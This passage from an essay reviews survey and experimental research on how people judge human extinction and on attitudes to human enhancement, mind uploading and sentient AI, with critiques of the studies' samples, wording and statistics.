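Good samples of minors are also hard to get. Harvard draws its young adults from a panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits by random selection, but such panels consist mainly of adults. Pollsters often reach teenagers through parents who have signed up to answer questionnaires online. The sample then depends on which parents sign up and which of them pass the survey on.

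Even a perfectly representative sample would have to be much larger to show how views change during childhood. The 2024 poll surveyed 1,017 teenagers, or about 170 for each year of age, which gives a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points for each year. The poll could therefore miss a real ten-point difference between 13-year-olds and 18-year-olds. Nearly all of this polling excludes children under 13, who have the longest to live with the outcome.

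## Experiments on how people judge human extinction

In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, two-thirds of respondents called possible human extinction a good reason not to build superintelligence. They may have been thinking of eight billion deaths or of the loss of humanity's future. Extinction would seem only slightly worse than a disaster that killed nearly everyone to someone concerned mainly with the deaths, but far worse to someone concerned with the lost future. Psychologists have tried to find out which view most people take, using a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit.

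### Parfit's comparison

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He assumed that each outcome is worse than the one before, and asked which of the two differences is greater. He believed that most people would choose the difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater.

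Nearly all the deaths occur in the step from peace to 99% of people dying. The step from 99% to 100% adds far fewer deaths but ends human history, most of which may still lie ahead. Parfit points out that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old.

Parfit thought that two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of the happiness that future people would have had. People who care little about total happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world would regret losing the greatest achievements in all three. So a person can accept Parfit's answer without believing that the unborn lose anything.

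The answer depends heavily on how many people would live in the future and how much their lives count. Suppose that *N* people are alive, that *F* people will live later unless humanity dies out, and that a future life counts for *w* times as much as a present one. If a catastrophe kills 80% of people, but the survivors recover and the future goes ahead as before, the loss is 0.8*N*. Killing the remaining 20% adds a loss of 0.2*N* + *wF*, which is greater than the first loss whenever *wF* is more than 0.6*N*. With eight billion people alive, 0.6*N* is 4.8 billion. Bostrom's estimate of *F*, which he considers conservative, is 10¹⁶. On that estimate, losing the last 20% is worse than losing the first 80%, even if a future life counts for only a millionth as much as a present one.

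People who say the first 80% is the greater loss might therefore give future lives practically no weight. But they might also expect the future to be short or miserable, doubt that the survivors would recover, or not have thought about the future.

### What changed people's answers

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) was the first paper to test Parfit's guess about most people. Its first study asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. Participants who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse (a correlation of 0.51).

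For the main experiment, Schubert and colleagues recruited 1,251 people in Britain and adapted Parfit's cases. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations of its own, and did not specify the kind of catastrophe. They also lowered the death toll in the non-extinction case from 99% to 80%, to make a recovery more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Schubert and colleagues counted participants as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between the second and third.

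They assigned participants at random to five versions:

- The control group read only the bare descriptions.
- In the zebra version, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people.
- In the sterilisation version, it left people unable to have children but killed nobody.
- The reminder version was the control version plus a request to consider the long-term consequences. It explained that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members and go on to a long future, but could not recover from losing everyone.
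- In the excellent-future version, a surviving humanity would live for a very long time without war, crime or depression.

Schubert and colleagues repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. They also gave the control and excellent-future versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table shows how many of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

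| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Excellent future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people, at least when they read only the descriptions. Schubert and colleagues think people feel so strongly for the victims that they overlook the long-term consequences. The researchers expected participants to feel less strongly about dead zebras, or about people who were sterile but alive, and so to pay more attention to extinction itself.

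Another possible explanation for the zebra result is that many people value wild animals mainly as members of a species but value humans as individuals. Such people would mind losing the last zebras more than losing most zebras, but could still think that each human death matters in its own right.

The sterilisation result is also ambiguous. If everyone became sterile, the last generation would grow old with nobody to look after it, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. If a fifth of people could still have children, everyone now alive would be spared much of that hardship. So even a participant who cared only about the living could think the step from 80% to 100% sterilisation was the greater one. In the American sample, the rise over the control group was small enough to be due to chance.

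The reminder more than doubled the share of people in both public samples who found extinction uniquely bad. But it also showed participants what the researchers wanted them to think about, and some may have answered accordingly. No group read the opposite reminder, to think about the billions of people who would die. If that reminder had moved answers just as far the other way, it would be hard to tell which reminder had corrected participants' judgments rather than steered them.

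The excellent-future version made the future long, happy and certain, but it also said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which the control version did not mention. Participants who did not care how many happy people there would be might still have minded that loss.

Among people devoted to reducing existential risk, 24 of the 28 in the control group who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgement may be what motivates people to work on the problem, but they could also have learned it from the work. The researchers recruited these participants partly through the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of the newsletter's readers must already have met Parfit's argument.

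### The student sample and age

The Oxford students were younger than the British public (24 versus 37 on average), but they also differed in education and in much else, so youth may not explain the gap between them (37% versus 23% in the control groups). Oxford was then home to the Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for research on existential risk, so some of the students may already have heard the argument.

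The gap between students and the public is also less certain than it looks, because the percentages leave out anyone who gave an unexpected ranking. A third of the students in the control group did so, compared with 17% of the British public. Some may have thought it kinder for everyone to die than for a fifth to live on in the ruins. If we count everyone in the control groups, 24 of 99 students (24%) and 50 of 257 members of the public (19%) found extinction uniquely bad. This difference of five points has a margin of error of about ten points.

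When the scenario described an excellent future, the students and the British public gave almost identical answers. A better test of the effect of age would compare younger and older people of similar education within one sample.

### How likely extinction would have to be

People who think human extinction would be terrible may still have good reasons to worry more about other things. For example, they may think extinction is very unlikely. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues examined this in five studies between July 2022 and March 2024, reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026). They surveyed 185 Americans, 143 people in China and another 251 Americans, then ran experiments on 1,000 and 568 Americans.

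In each of the three surveys, about two-thirds of participants said extinction within the next 100 years would be bad. Between 21% and 27% called it neither good nor bad, and 6% to 9% called it good. When given a list of reasons why it might be bad, participants gave the most support to the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die.

The median estimate of the likelihood of human extinction this century was 5% in the United States and 15% in China. Coleman and colleagues then asked how likely extinction would have to be for preventing it to become the highest priority of governments and society. The median answers were 30% in the US and 40% in China. Most participants (71% in the US and 64% in China) gave a threshold above their own estimate. The differences between the countries could be due to chance.

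Coleman and colleagues compare these answers with expected value theory, in which one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and chooses the action with the highest total. A 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is worth 100 lives, so it is better than saving one life for certain. A 5% chance that eight billion people will die amounts to 400 million expected deaths, even without counting future people, so waiting until the chance reaches 30% seems reckless by this standard.

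Expected value theory sets no fixed probability at which a risk becomes the top priority, because the value of an action depends on how much it would reduce the risk. If nothing could be done, even a 90% chance of extinction would be no reason to spend money on preventing it. A programme that cut the chance from 5% to 4.9% would save eight million lives in expectation. In the first survey, 92% of the Americans thought that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore these beliefs in detail. Some participants may have thought that healthcare spending was more likely to achieve something.

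The answers about priorities were also inconsistent. In the first American survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. Since 71% of the same people set the required chance above their own estimate, at least a third must have done both. When the later American sample had to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Only transport and car crashes ranked lower. People may agree that almost any serious problem should come first when they aren't asked to compare it with others.

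### Two attempts to change priorities

If people set priorities by comparing the chance of extinction with the minimum chance they think would justify acting, then lowering that minimum should make them prioritize extinction more. Coleman and colleagues tested this on 1,000 Americans. Half of them first said how likely a threat to a city of one million people would have to be to become the top priority. Then everyone answered the same question about a threat to the whole world.

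The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so anyone who counted only expected deaths should have required a chance 8,000 times smaller for the world. Hardly anyone can have lowered it that much, but thinking about the city first reduced the median required chance for the world from 20% to 9.5%. The city question had no clear effect on priorities. Participants compared reducing extinction risks with each of five current issues on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the current issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction). The average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

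The other experiment taught expected value directly. About half of the 568 participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the chance of a disaster by the harm it would do, with examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands. Most learned the method, since 85% got at least two of the three practice problems right. The researchers then told them to apply it to the questions about extinction.

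The trained participants' priorities were almost the same as those of the untrained group (−0.69 and −0.68). The median required chance barely changed, from 22% to 20%. But the training lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, so more of the trained participants (77%, compared with 61%) set the required chance above their estimate. Perhaps practising on unlikely disasters led them to think of extinction as another unlikely disaster.

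Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. They also mention that participants may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction, or may already have been reasoning in roughly this way. Comparing the two experiments casts some doubt on the idea that priorities are fixed. Without any intervention, participants leaned towards preventing extinction in the first experiment (0.54) and towards current issues in the second (−0.68). That gap is 12 times as large as the effect of the city question, although both samples were Americans recruited from the same website, two months apart. The first experiment asked for participants' priorities before their own estimates, and the second reversed the order, so question order may have affected priorities more than anything the researchers tried to teach.

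All these participants were volunteers, mostly from online panels, and none of the samples was nationally representative. ORI's *The End of the World* describes a project begun in May 2025 that will use nationally representative surveys as well as experiments.

### Whether people are making a mistake

Schubert and colleagues doubt that the control group's answers reflect well-considered views, and suggest that more people might find extinction uniquely bad if they reflected more carefully. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Schubert (2019) hopes that such research will reveal "potential biases to correct for". Warren, who edits the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, also took the results to suggest cognitive biases that reflection might help people overcome.

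Many people answered differently after reading the reminder about the long term, which supports this view. Participants who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how well people resist a tempting first answer, were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This association was weak, with an odds ratio of 1.2 in the American sample (1 would mean no association), and a high score on the test does not show that someone's ethical judgments are correct.

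Some philosophers would agree with the control group however long they reflected. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four things that might make extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that only the pain, death and trauma count. She relies on Scanlon's version of contractualism, in which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Only individuals can reject a principle, and only for reasons of their own. If we never create someone, there is nobody to bear a burden or object.

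Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that people have an interest in receiving benefits as well as in avoiding burdens. They draw on Parfit's argument, in his last paper, that existing can be good for you even though never existing would not have been worse for you. They argue that if we let humanity die out, we reject an outcome that would be good for the people who could have lived and choose one that is not. They also point out that if someone's life would be terrible, it would be in that person's interests for us not to create them, so the interests of people who do not yet exist can give us reasons.

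Finneron-Burns can answer that a person with a terrible life could object to having been created, whereas nobody exists to object when a happy person is never created. Beard and Kaczmarek would consider the happy person's view in the outcome where she exists and is glad to. They disagree about whether a person whose existence depends on our choice can have a claim on that choice. Even if she can, under Scanlon's theory we consider each person's objection separately rather than adding them up, so 10¹⁶ possible people need not outweigh those now alive.

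In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) found evidence that ordinary people do not agree with Finneron-Burns. They asked 157 Americans to imagine adding one extremely happy person to a world of a million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy. On a scale from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better), the average answer was 5.06. The average for adding an extremely unhappy person was 3.08. Someone who thought that only existing people mattered should have rated adding the happy person a 4.

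But participants did not think that more happy people are always better. In another of the studies, they preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but did not prefer 10 billion to 1 billion. Parfit discusses a similar view, on which the total happiness in any one period matters only up to a limit. Someone who holds this view can see no point in a larger population this century and still think it would be terrible if no one lived in any later century.

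These averages may represent almost no one's views. Reinstein, of The Unjournal, which commissions evaluations of research, reports two reviews of the paper by Caviola and colleagues. One reviewer expects the results to change with the choices offered to participants. The other objects that averaging many different moral positions produces a position nobody holds, and wonders whether some participants answered at random. In one study, fewer than half of the participants could tell that two populations had the same total happiness.

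The paper also reports a much clearer mistake. When participants compared two miserable populations, they tended to prefer the one with an extra 1,000 people in near-maximal suffering, because those people were slightly less miserable than the rest and so raised the average. But when asked in general terms, they said that adding such people would be bad. Over a third of those who judged unhappy populations contradicted themselves in this way. One can call this an error without assuming any moral theory, because the participants' own judgements conflict. In *The psychology of population ethics*, an online discussion of the findings, one of the researchers advises against basing policies on such reactions.

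There is no comparable evidence of a mistake about extinction, because each of Schubert and colleagues' participants read only one version. Comparing the groups can still give a rough idea of how views are distributed, assuming that the groups were alike and that anyone who found extinction uniquely bad in one version would also have done so in the versions with higher totals. On those assumptions, about 23% of the British participants would find extinction uniquely bad without any prompting, another 27% once reminded of the long term, and a further 26% only if the future were excellent. Another 23% would not do so even then.

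The 27% fit the idea that people neglect the future, but the 26% do not, since a reminder was not enough for them. They seem to think that the future's value depends on what it will be like, which is a reasonable view. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, by Mogensen, also says that the case for reducing extinction risk depends largely on how good the future would be. The 23% who still thought that the first 80% of deaths mattered more are the most likely to share Finneron-Burns's view. So neither neglect nor a principled concern for existing people explains most of the answers.

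Concern for existing people would also not justify ranking extinction below law and order, because 400 million expected deaths is an enormous number even if no future person counts. Participants who ranked extinction low must have had some other reason, such as doubting that governments can reduce the risk or feeling a stronger duty to people who are suffering now. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine such preferences closely.

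Experimenters could show the same participants both a reminder of the future and a reminder of the victims, then ask which answer they stand by, to find out how many people would change their minds. They could also ask whether participants expect survivors to rebuild. If someone's answer depends on a false belief about that, better information will correct it without any moral argument. But if someone has considered both the future and the victims and still cares mainly about people now alive, no experiment can show that they are wrong. That takes an argument like Beard and Kaczmarek's, or reflective equilibrium, in which principles and judgements are adjusted to fit each other.

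None of these experiments included successors to humanity. Including them would help to separate people's reasons for objecting to extinction. People who object because of the deaths should find extinction hardly any better if thriving AIs take over afterwards. People who object to the loss of happiness or of science and art should think that such successors make up for much of it, provided that the AIs can be happy or would carry on the work. If people still thought that most of the future's value had been lost, it would have to be because they care about humanity in particular.

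## Studies of attitudes to enhancement, mind uploading and digital minds

Humanity could change a great deal without dying out. People might enhance their bodies, upload their minds, or live alongside AIs that have their own experiences. Psychologists and sociologists have studied attitudes to all three, mostly with attitude scales.

### How an attitude scale works

Brooks, Rehbein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be too proud of this technological terror you've constructed*, built a scale to measure support for transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. They started with ten statements and kept five. These endorse cloning to extend life, gene therapy against ageing, uploading one's mind to a supercomputer before death, nanotechnology to enhance human abilities, and technology to "evolve humankind". Respondents rate each statement from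 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the average is their score. Averaging several answers measures an attitude better than a single question does, because it cancels out many of the errors that occur when people misread questions or answer carelessly.

Combining the statements makes sense only if people who agree with one tend to agree with the others. Researchers usually check this with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. In its simplest form it depends on the number of items, *k*, and the average correlation between them, *r*:

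α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The average correlation between the five statements was 0.57, so alpha is 5 × 0.57 / (1 + 4 × 0.57), or 0.87. Most researchers accept an alpha above 0.7 or 0.8. But alpha also rises with the number of items. Twenty statements with an average correlation of only 0.2 would reach 0.83, although they would have little in common. Two people can also get the same score for different reasons. Someone who scores 4 may be lukewarm about everything, or may strongly support gene therapy and strongly oppose uploading.

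Factor analysis identifies groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. Ćuk and Batarelo Kokić (2026), in *Techno-optimism or Thoughtful Scepticism?*, applied it to a 14-item questionnaire on human enhancement, which 238 Croatian secondary school students answered in 2024. They dropped three items that worked badly and found two groups among the rest. Six items expressed optimism, such as "Human enhancement technologies should be developed", and five expressed scepticism, such as "Human enhancement technologies are a threat". Alpha was 0.88 for the optimism items and 0.83 for the scepticism items.

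A model with two separate attitudes fit the students' answers poorly. It scored 0.16 on one standard measure of misfit, where anything above about 0.1 is poor. The two attitudes were also almost uncorrelated (−0.05), although one would expect students who saw the technologies as a threat to be less keen on developing them. Many students may be ambivalent, or some may agree with whatever they read, which would raise their scores on both attitudes and hide a real opposition between them.

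The students in Ćuk and Batarelo Kokić's study leaned slightly towards scepticism, averaging 3.14 per item for scepticism and 2.90 for optimism on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers conclude that the students were more optimistic than sceptical because they compare average total scores, which were 17.4 for optimism and 15.7 for scepticism, but the optimism total includes one more item.

### Who favours enhancement

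Brooks and colleagues gave their transhumanism scale to 6,840 people, whose average age was 25. Most were fans of some kind of fiction, though not always science fiction.

| Group | Number | Average score (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| *Star Wars* fans | 236 | 4.8 |
| Furries (fans of animal characters with human traits) | 1,507 | 4.5 |
| Anime fans | 4,770 | 4.1 |
| Students at a Texas university | 327 | 2.9 |

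Group membership accounted for about 4% of the variation in scores, and being a man for only 0.4%. The 4% understates how much the groups differed, because *Star Wars* fans and students, who were almost two points apart on a seven-point scale, together made up only 8% of the sample. A gap of that size is very large for research of this kind. Even so, the whole sample's average rating for uploading was 3.7, just below the midpoint.

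Science fiction may make people more open to a posthuman future, but people who already like the idea may also seek out the fiction. The students differed from the fans in other ways too. They came from a conservative part of Texas, and four-fifths of them were not men. Nobody asked them what they watched or read.

Brooks and colleagues did not report results by age. Cobzeanu, Cobzeanu and colleagues (2026), in *How disability and assistive technologies knowledge might shape transhumanist orientations*, put the same five statements to 863 Romanians aged 19 to 45 and found no significant link between age and their answers. But the average respondent was 23, so there were few older people to compare with the young. People who described their contact with disabled people as positive were slightly more favourable to transhumanism, but this accounted for less than 2% of the variation.

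Among the Croatian students, neither optimism nor scepticism differed significantly between the four school years or between boys and girls. School results made more difference. Students with "excellent" results averaged 3.3 per item for scepticism, compared with 2.5 for the lowest-achieving group, whose results were "good". The gap is large (about 0.9 standard deviations), but the lowest group had only 35 students. Ćuk and Batarelo Kokić think the better students were more critical and more aware of ethical problems. Another possibility is that students who already do well have less to gain from enhancement, and more to lose if everyone else can have it. All the students lived in dormitories and received the questionnaire at group meetings there, so they may not be typical of Croatian teenagers.

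Brstilo Lovrić, Singbo and Zujić (2026), in *Attitudes of Croatian Citizens Toward AI-Based Body Augmentation*, asked 500 people whether they would augment their own bodies with AI. Only 14.5% would do so to preserve their health and prevent disease, 11.3% to gain unusual strength and endurance, 9.3% to pay or open doors without touching anything, and 8.9% to control devices by thought. 10.4% would have their bodies frozen in the hope that a future AI could revive them. The wording of the question probably matters. Brstilo Lovrić and colleagues mention an American survey in which 48% of internet users called freezing an "exciting idea" that they planned to explore, which is much easier to agree with than committing to it.

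The age comparison covers only about 280 of the 500 respondents. It showed significant differences for three of the five uses.

| Use | Willing, 15–34 | Willing, 35 and over | Undecided, 15–34 | Undecided, 35 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving health | 22% | 10% | 24% | 23% |
| Unusual strength and endurance | 15% | 12% | 40% | 16% |
| Controlling devices by thought | 15% | 12% | 33% | 16% |

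Young people were clearly more willing than their elders only when the purpose was health, and even that result comes from 12 young people out of 54. For strength and thought control, the main difference was that more young people were undecided. The overall association with age was weak (Cramér's V between 0.15 and 0.24, on a scale from 0 to 1). Brstilo Lovrić and colleagues interpret the indecision as an early stage of cultural adaptation to transhumanist ideas. If they are right, more of these young people should come to accept augmentation later. But some may be undecided because they have never thought about the subject, and they could come to oppose it as much as their parents do.

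### Therapy and enhancement

People are much more willing to accept technology that restores a lost ability than technology that adds a new one. *Transhumanist Scenarios of the (Post)Human Future* (Brstilo Lovrić, Blašković and Singbo, 2025) reports earlier findings that 81% of young Croatians would support implanting an artificial body part after an accident. About a third would use products to improve their concentration and memory, a quarter would accept a chip to monitor and protect their health, and a fifth were interested in products to improve their mood. In the same line of research, fewer than 10% of Zagreb students would have a chip implanted to identify themselves or open doors.

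The 2025 paper itself is based on interviews with 14 Croatian experts in technical and social fields. They similarly welcomed medical uses but feared that enhancement would alienate people from one another, make them dependent on technology and deepen inequality. *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (Thornton, Lang and colleagues, 2024) reviews research from other countries that found the same pattern. In a 2016 Pew poll, about two-thirds of Americans worried about brain chips that would help healthy people concentrate and process information.

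The line between therapy and enhancement is hard to draw. A vaccine gives a healthy person a resistance to disease that she would not naturally have, yet few people who accept vaccines think of themselves as enhanced. Only 14.5% of the Croatian adults would augment their bodies to prevent disease, although prevention might seem close to therapy. They may have objected more to having AI inside the body than to improving their health. To find out, researchers would have to describe the same implant to everyone and vary only its purpose.

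Young people can also reject enhancement when it would replace something they value. In Poland, 1,286 people aged 18 to 25 rated 24 statements about education, three for each of eight theories, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The transhumanist theory was the only one they rejected on average, scoring 1.22 points below the average of the other seven. Women rated it 0.13 points lower than men did, and university students rated it 0.25 points lower than secondary school students did.

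The size of the gap is partly due to how the researchers worded the statements. One transhumanist statement was that traditional teaching should be replaced with "genetic and technological modifications, and pharmacotherapies". A statement from a rival theory was that a well-educated person can learn from their own mistakes, which hardly anyone would deny. Someone could reject the transhumanist statement and still welcome a safe pill that made revision easier. The respondents were also recruited through social media, so they don't necessarily represent young Poles in general.

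### Who approves of mind uploading

Most psychological research on mind uploading comes from a group in Helsinki. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies in which a total of 952 people read a story based on an idea of the roboticist Hans Moravec. In the story, a scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his brain cells one by one and copy their workings to a computer. When the last cell has been replaced, his body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal" on a seven-point scale.

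The participants were 268 Americans from an online work platform, two groups of visitors to a Finnish public library (160 and 221 people), and 303 Finnish students. In all four samples, people who knew and liked science fiction approved more, and people who cared about moral purity, measured partly by a question about whether chastity is an important virtue, approved less. In the second library group and among the students, approval was also lower among people who were easily disgusted by sex, for example by overhearing strangers having sex. People who were easily disgusted by dirt and germs were no more likely to condemn the scientist.

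Older people condemned him more in all three samples that covered a wide range of ages. The difference was about 0.02 points per year, so a 70-year-old would on average be about one point harsher than a 20-year-old. Once Laakasuo and colleagues allowed for purity and, in one sample, disgust, age no longer had a clear effect. Purity may therefore explain the age gap, if older people are harsher because they care more about it. Laakasuo and colleagues also suggest that younger people have grown up with films and books about transferring minds.

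All these results are correlations. The experimenters also varied some details of the story at random, but none had a detectable effect: whether the scientist moved into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain, whether his heart stopped as well as his brain, and whether the story described how he felt afterwards. Only about 40 people read each version in the first of these comparisons, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The final set of traits accounted for 32% of the variation in approval in the second library group, but only 9% among the students.

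In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo et al. (2021) studied how Machiavellianism and psychopathy relate to approval of mind uploading among 1,007 English-speaking adults. People higher in Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends, approved of uploading more, partly because they had more utilitarian moral attitudes. Psychopathy was not associated with approval. Laakasuo et al. take this to support a worry among AI safety researchers that callous and selfish people would be the first to upload themselves and would abuse the power it gave them. The evidence for that is indirect, because people who approve of a fictional scientist uploading himself may not want to do the same. The link also does not imply that most people who approve are Machiavellian.

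In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) reported further results from the same data collection, comparing people's approval by what they thought happens after death. On the seven-point scale, average approval was 4.58 among those who believed that consciousness ends with the body, 4.21 among those who were unsure, and 3.91 among those who believed in some kind of afterlife. People who felt that their lives mattered in the universe also tended to approve less, though the correlation of −0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation.

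Uploading may appeal less to people who already expect to survive death, or who feel that their lives matter even if they don't last forever. Laakasuo and colleagues call these analyses exploratory because they had not preregistered them. The 2021 and 2023 papers also use the same respondents, so they are not two independent tests. About two-thirds of the respondents were atheists or agnostics, and a more religious sample would probably have approved of uploading less overall.

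Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive uploading, but in the story the scientist wakes up in the computer. Torres would say that he dies and a copy wakes up. In the 2023 version, the researchers had the body die so that readers would not imagine two copies of the same mind. This makes the answers easier to interpret, but they are about uploading that the person survives. Someone who approved of the scientist's choice in the story might still refuse the real procedure because she expected it to kill her.

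Thornton and colleagues gave people much longer to think about uploading. They built a website around clips from the television series *Upload* and the video game *Soma*, and 128 people spent an average of 71 minutes on it. Participants saw continued contact with loved ones as the main benefit of uploading. Just over half would want a physical body afterwards, although many did not want a robot body. The least popular option was to live as an avatar in a virtual world. Some people who oppose uploading may therefore object to a particular kind of afterlife rather than to uploading itself. People who volunteer for such a study are likely to be more curious about uploading than most.

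### What disgust can show about a judgement

If disgust makes people condemn uploading, their judgement may be a prejudice, or it may reflect something they have noticed but cannot explain. In 1997 the bioethicist Leon Kass defended the second view in the case of human cloning, arguing that revulsion can express a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that people have felt the same revulsion at homosexuality and interracial marriage, and that disgust has long helped keep despised groups subordinate. She thinks the law should give disgust no weight.

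If a link with an irrelevant trait is enough to discredit a moral judgement, the Helsinki findings discredit much of the approval of uploading as well as the condemnation, so they help Nussbaum less than they first seem to. How someone feels about overhearing strangers having sex has no bearing on whether uploading is wrong, so if that feeling goes with condemnation, something irrelevant may be influencing the judgement. But approval goes with enjoying science fiction and being willing to manipulate people, and neither trait makes someone a better judge of uploading.

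It is also doubtful that disgust at uploading drives most of the condemnation. When Laakasuo and colleagues asked how disgusting or "dirty" the scientist's actions were, the average rating was between 2.7 and 2.9 out of 7. They measured how easily people are disgusted in general, but people who are easily disgusted may also differ from others in upbringing, religion or many other ways. The purity scale consists mostly of moral opinions, so it does not measure a feeling. Someone who believes that the body is sacred may be mistaken, but that belief gives them a reason to object to the scientist's actions and may also cause their disgust.

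Laakasuo and colleagues speculate that people's real objection is to treating a human mind as an object. A Kantian would take that objection seriously whether or not disgust accompanied it. Disgust could then have drawn some people's attention to a good reason, much as fear can draw attention to a real danger. Other people may have no reason beyond their disgust.

A practical test is to ask people for their reasons and see whether their judgment changes when those reasons no longer apply. Suppose a man says uploading is wrong because it kills the scientist. If he condemns it just as strongly after accepting, for the sake of argument, that the scientist survives, he had some other reason or none. Under Savulescu and colleagues' method, deliberators would then ask whether any serious ethical theory supports his remaining condemnation. None of the Helsinki studies included such a test, so they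 give no grounds for dismissing or trusting participants' condemnation of uploading.

### AI with feelings of its own

Unlike an uploaded person, a digital mind that began as software was never human, and people's views of it depend partly on whether they think it can feel anything. The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey has tracked American opinion on this since 2021. In 2023, 71% of respondents agreed that sentient AIs, meaning AIs with feelings such as happiness and suffering, would deserve respect, and 38% supported legal rights for them. But 69% supported a ban on sentient AI, and 63% supported a ban on AI that is smarter than humans. Both moral concern for AIs and the feeling that AI was a threat had risen since 2021.

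People can respect sentient AIs and still want to ban them. Someone may oppose creating minds that can suffer because we would owe them something, just as one can oppose breeding dogs that cannot breathe properly without disliking the dogs. Others who favour a ban probably just feel threatened. The figures alone do not show how many people had each reason, but the two groups would want different laws. If somebody built a sentient AI despite the ban, the first group would want to protect it, while the second might want to switch it off.

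In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, fewer than half of those who rejected superhuman AI under current conditions wanted a permanent ban. Many of the 63% who supported a ban in 2023 may likewise have wanted it to last only until the technology was safe. Support for legal rights also varies between surveys, and in YouGov's 2026 poll it was well below 38% in every age group.

At least one later wave, Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024*, covers 1,099 Americans from a panel run by Ipsos and 1,510 from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in research. It used both sources to see whether they give the same answers, and the title of a related post, *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes*, suggests that they sometimes do not. This is a problem for the uploading research, because both the sample of 1,007 and the visitors to Thornton and colleagues' website came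 from Prolific. A biased panel makes the average level of approval for uploading a poor guide to what the public thinks, though it does not necessarily distort the link between, say, belief in an afterlife and approval of uploading.

AI researchers and the public have similar expectations about whether and when AI systems will have subjective experience. In a 2025 paper, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 838 American adults how likely it was that such systems would exist by certain dates. The table shows the median answers.

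| AI with subjective experience will exist | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| By 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

The public was a little more likely to believe that such AI already existed or would come soon, but also more likely to think it would never come. In both groups, more people supported than opposed protecting the welfare of such AI, though far fewer supported this than supported protecting animals or the environment. Both groups were divided on whether anyone should create such systems. Most people in both groups wanted AI developers to put safeguards in place now.

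These estimates depend partly on how the question is asked. In the 2023 AIMS survey, the median forecast was that sentient AI was five years away, whereas the typical member of the public in the 2025 paper thought AI with subjective experience had less than an even chance of existing by 2034. "Sentient" and "subjective experience" do not mean quite the same thing, and someone who has to name a year cannot express much doubt. It is also unclear how far AI researchers count as experts here, since they know how the systems work but scientists and philosophers have not agreed on what makes anything conscious. Both the public and the researchers recognised this, and thought that judging whether an AI has experiences would take several disciplines.

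None of these researchers asked the public directly whether an AI successor to humanity would be acceptable. The closest questions were about people changing themselves. Brooks and colleagues' respondents gave "evolving" humankind an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, the highest of the five statements, but a person can want better humans without wanting machines to replace them. The 69% who would ban sentient AI presumably do not want it to take over the Earth while humans are still here. Some of them might feel differently if humanity were dying out anyway and the alternative was an empty planet. To find out how many people accept successionism, a pollster would have to ask about each situation separately and specify whether the successors could feel anything.

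## Citizens' assemblies and other deliberation among adults

A person who answers a poll about superintelligence usually has a few seconds to think and no one to discuss it with. In deliberation, participants receive information and exchange reasons before they answer. If this works as intended, their answers should be closer to Rawls's considered judgements than poll answers are, and should be stronger evidence of what is right.

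### How people deliberate

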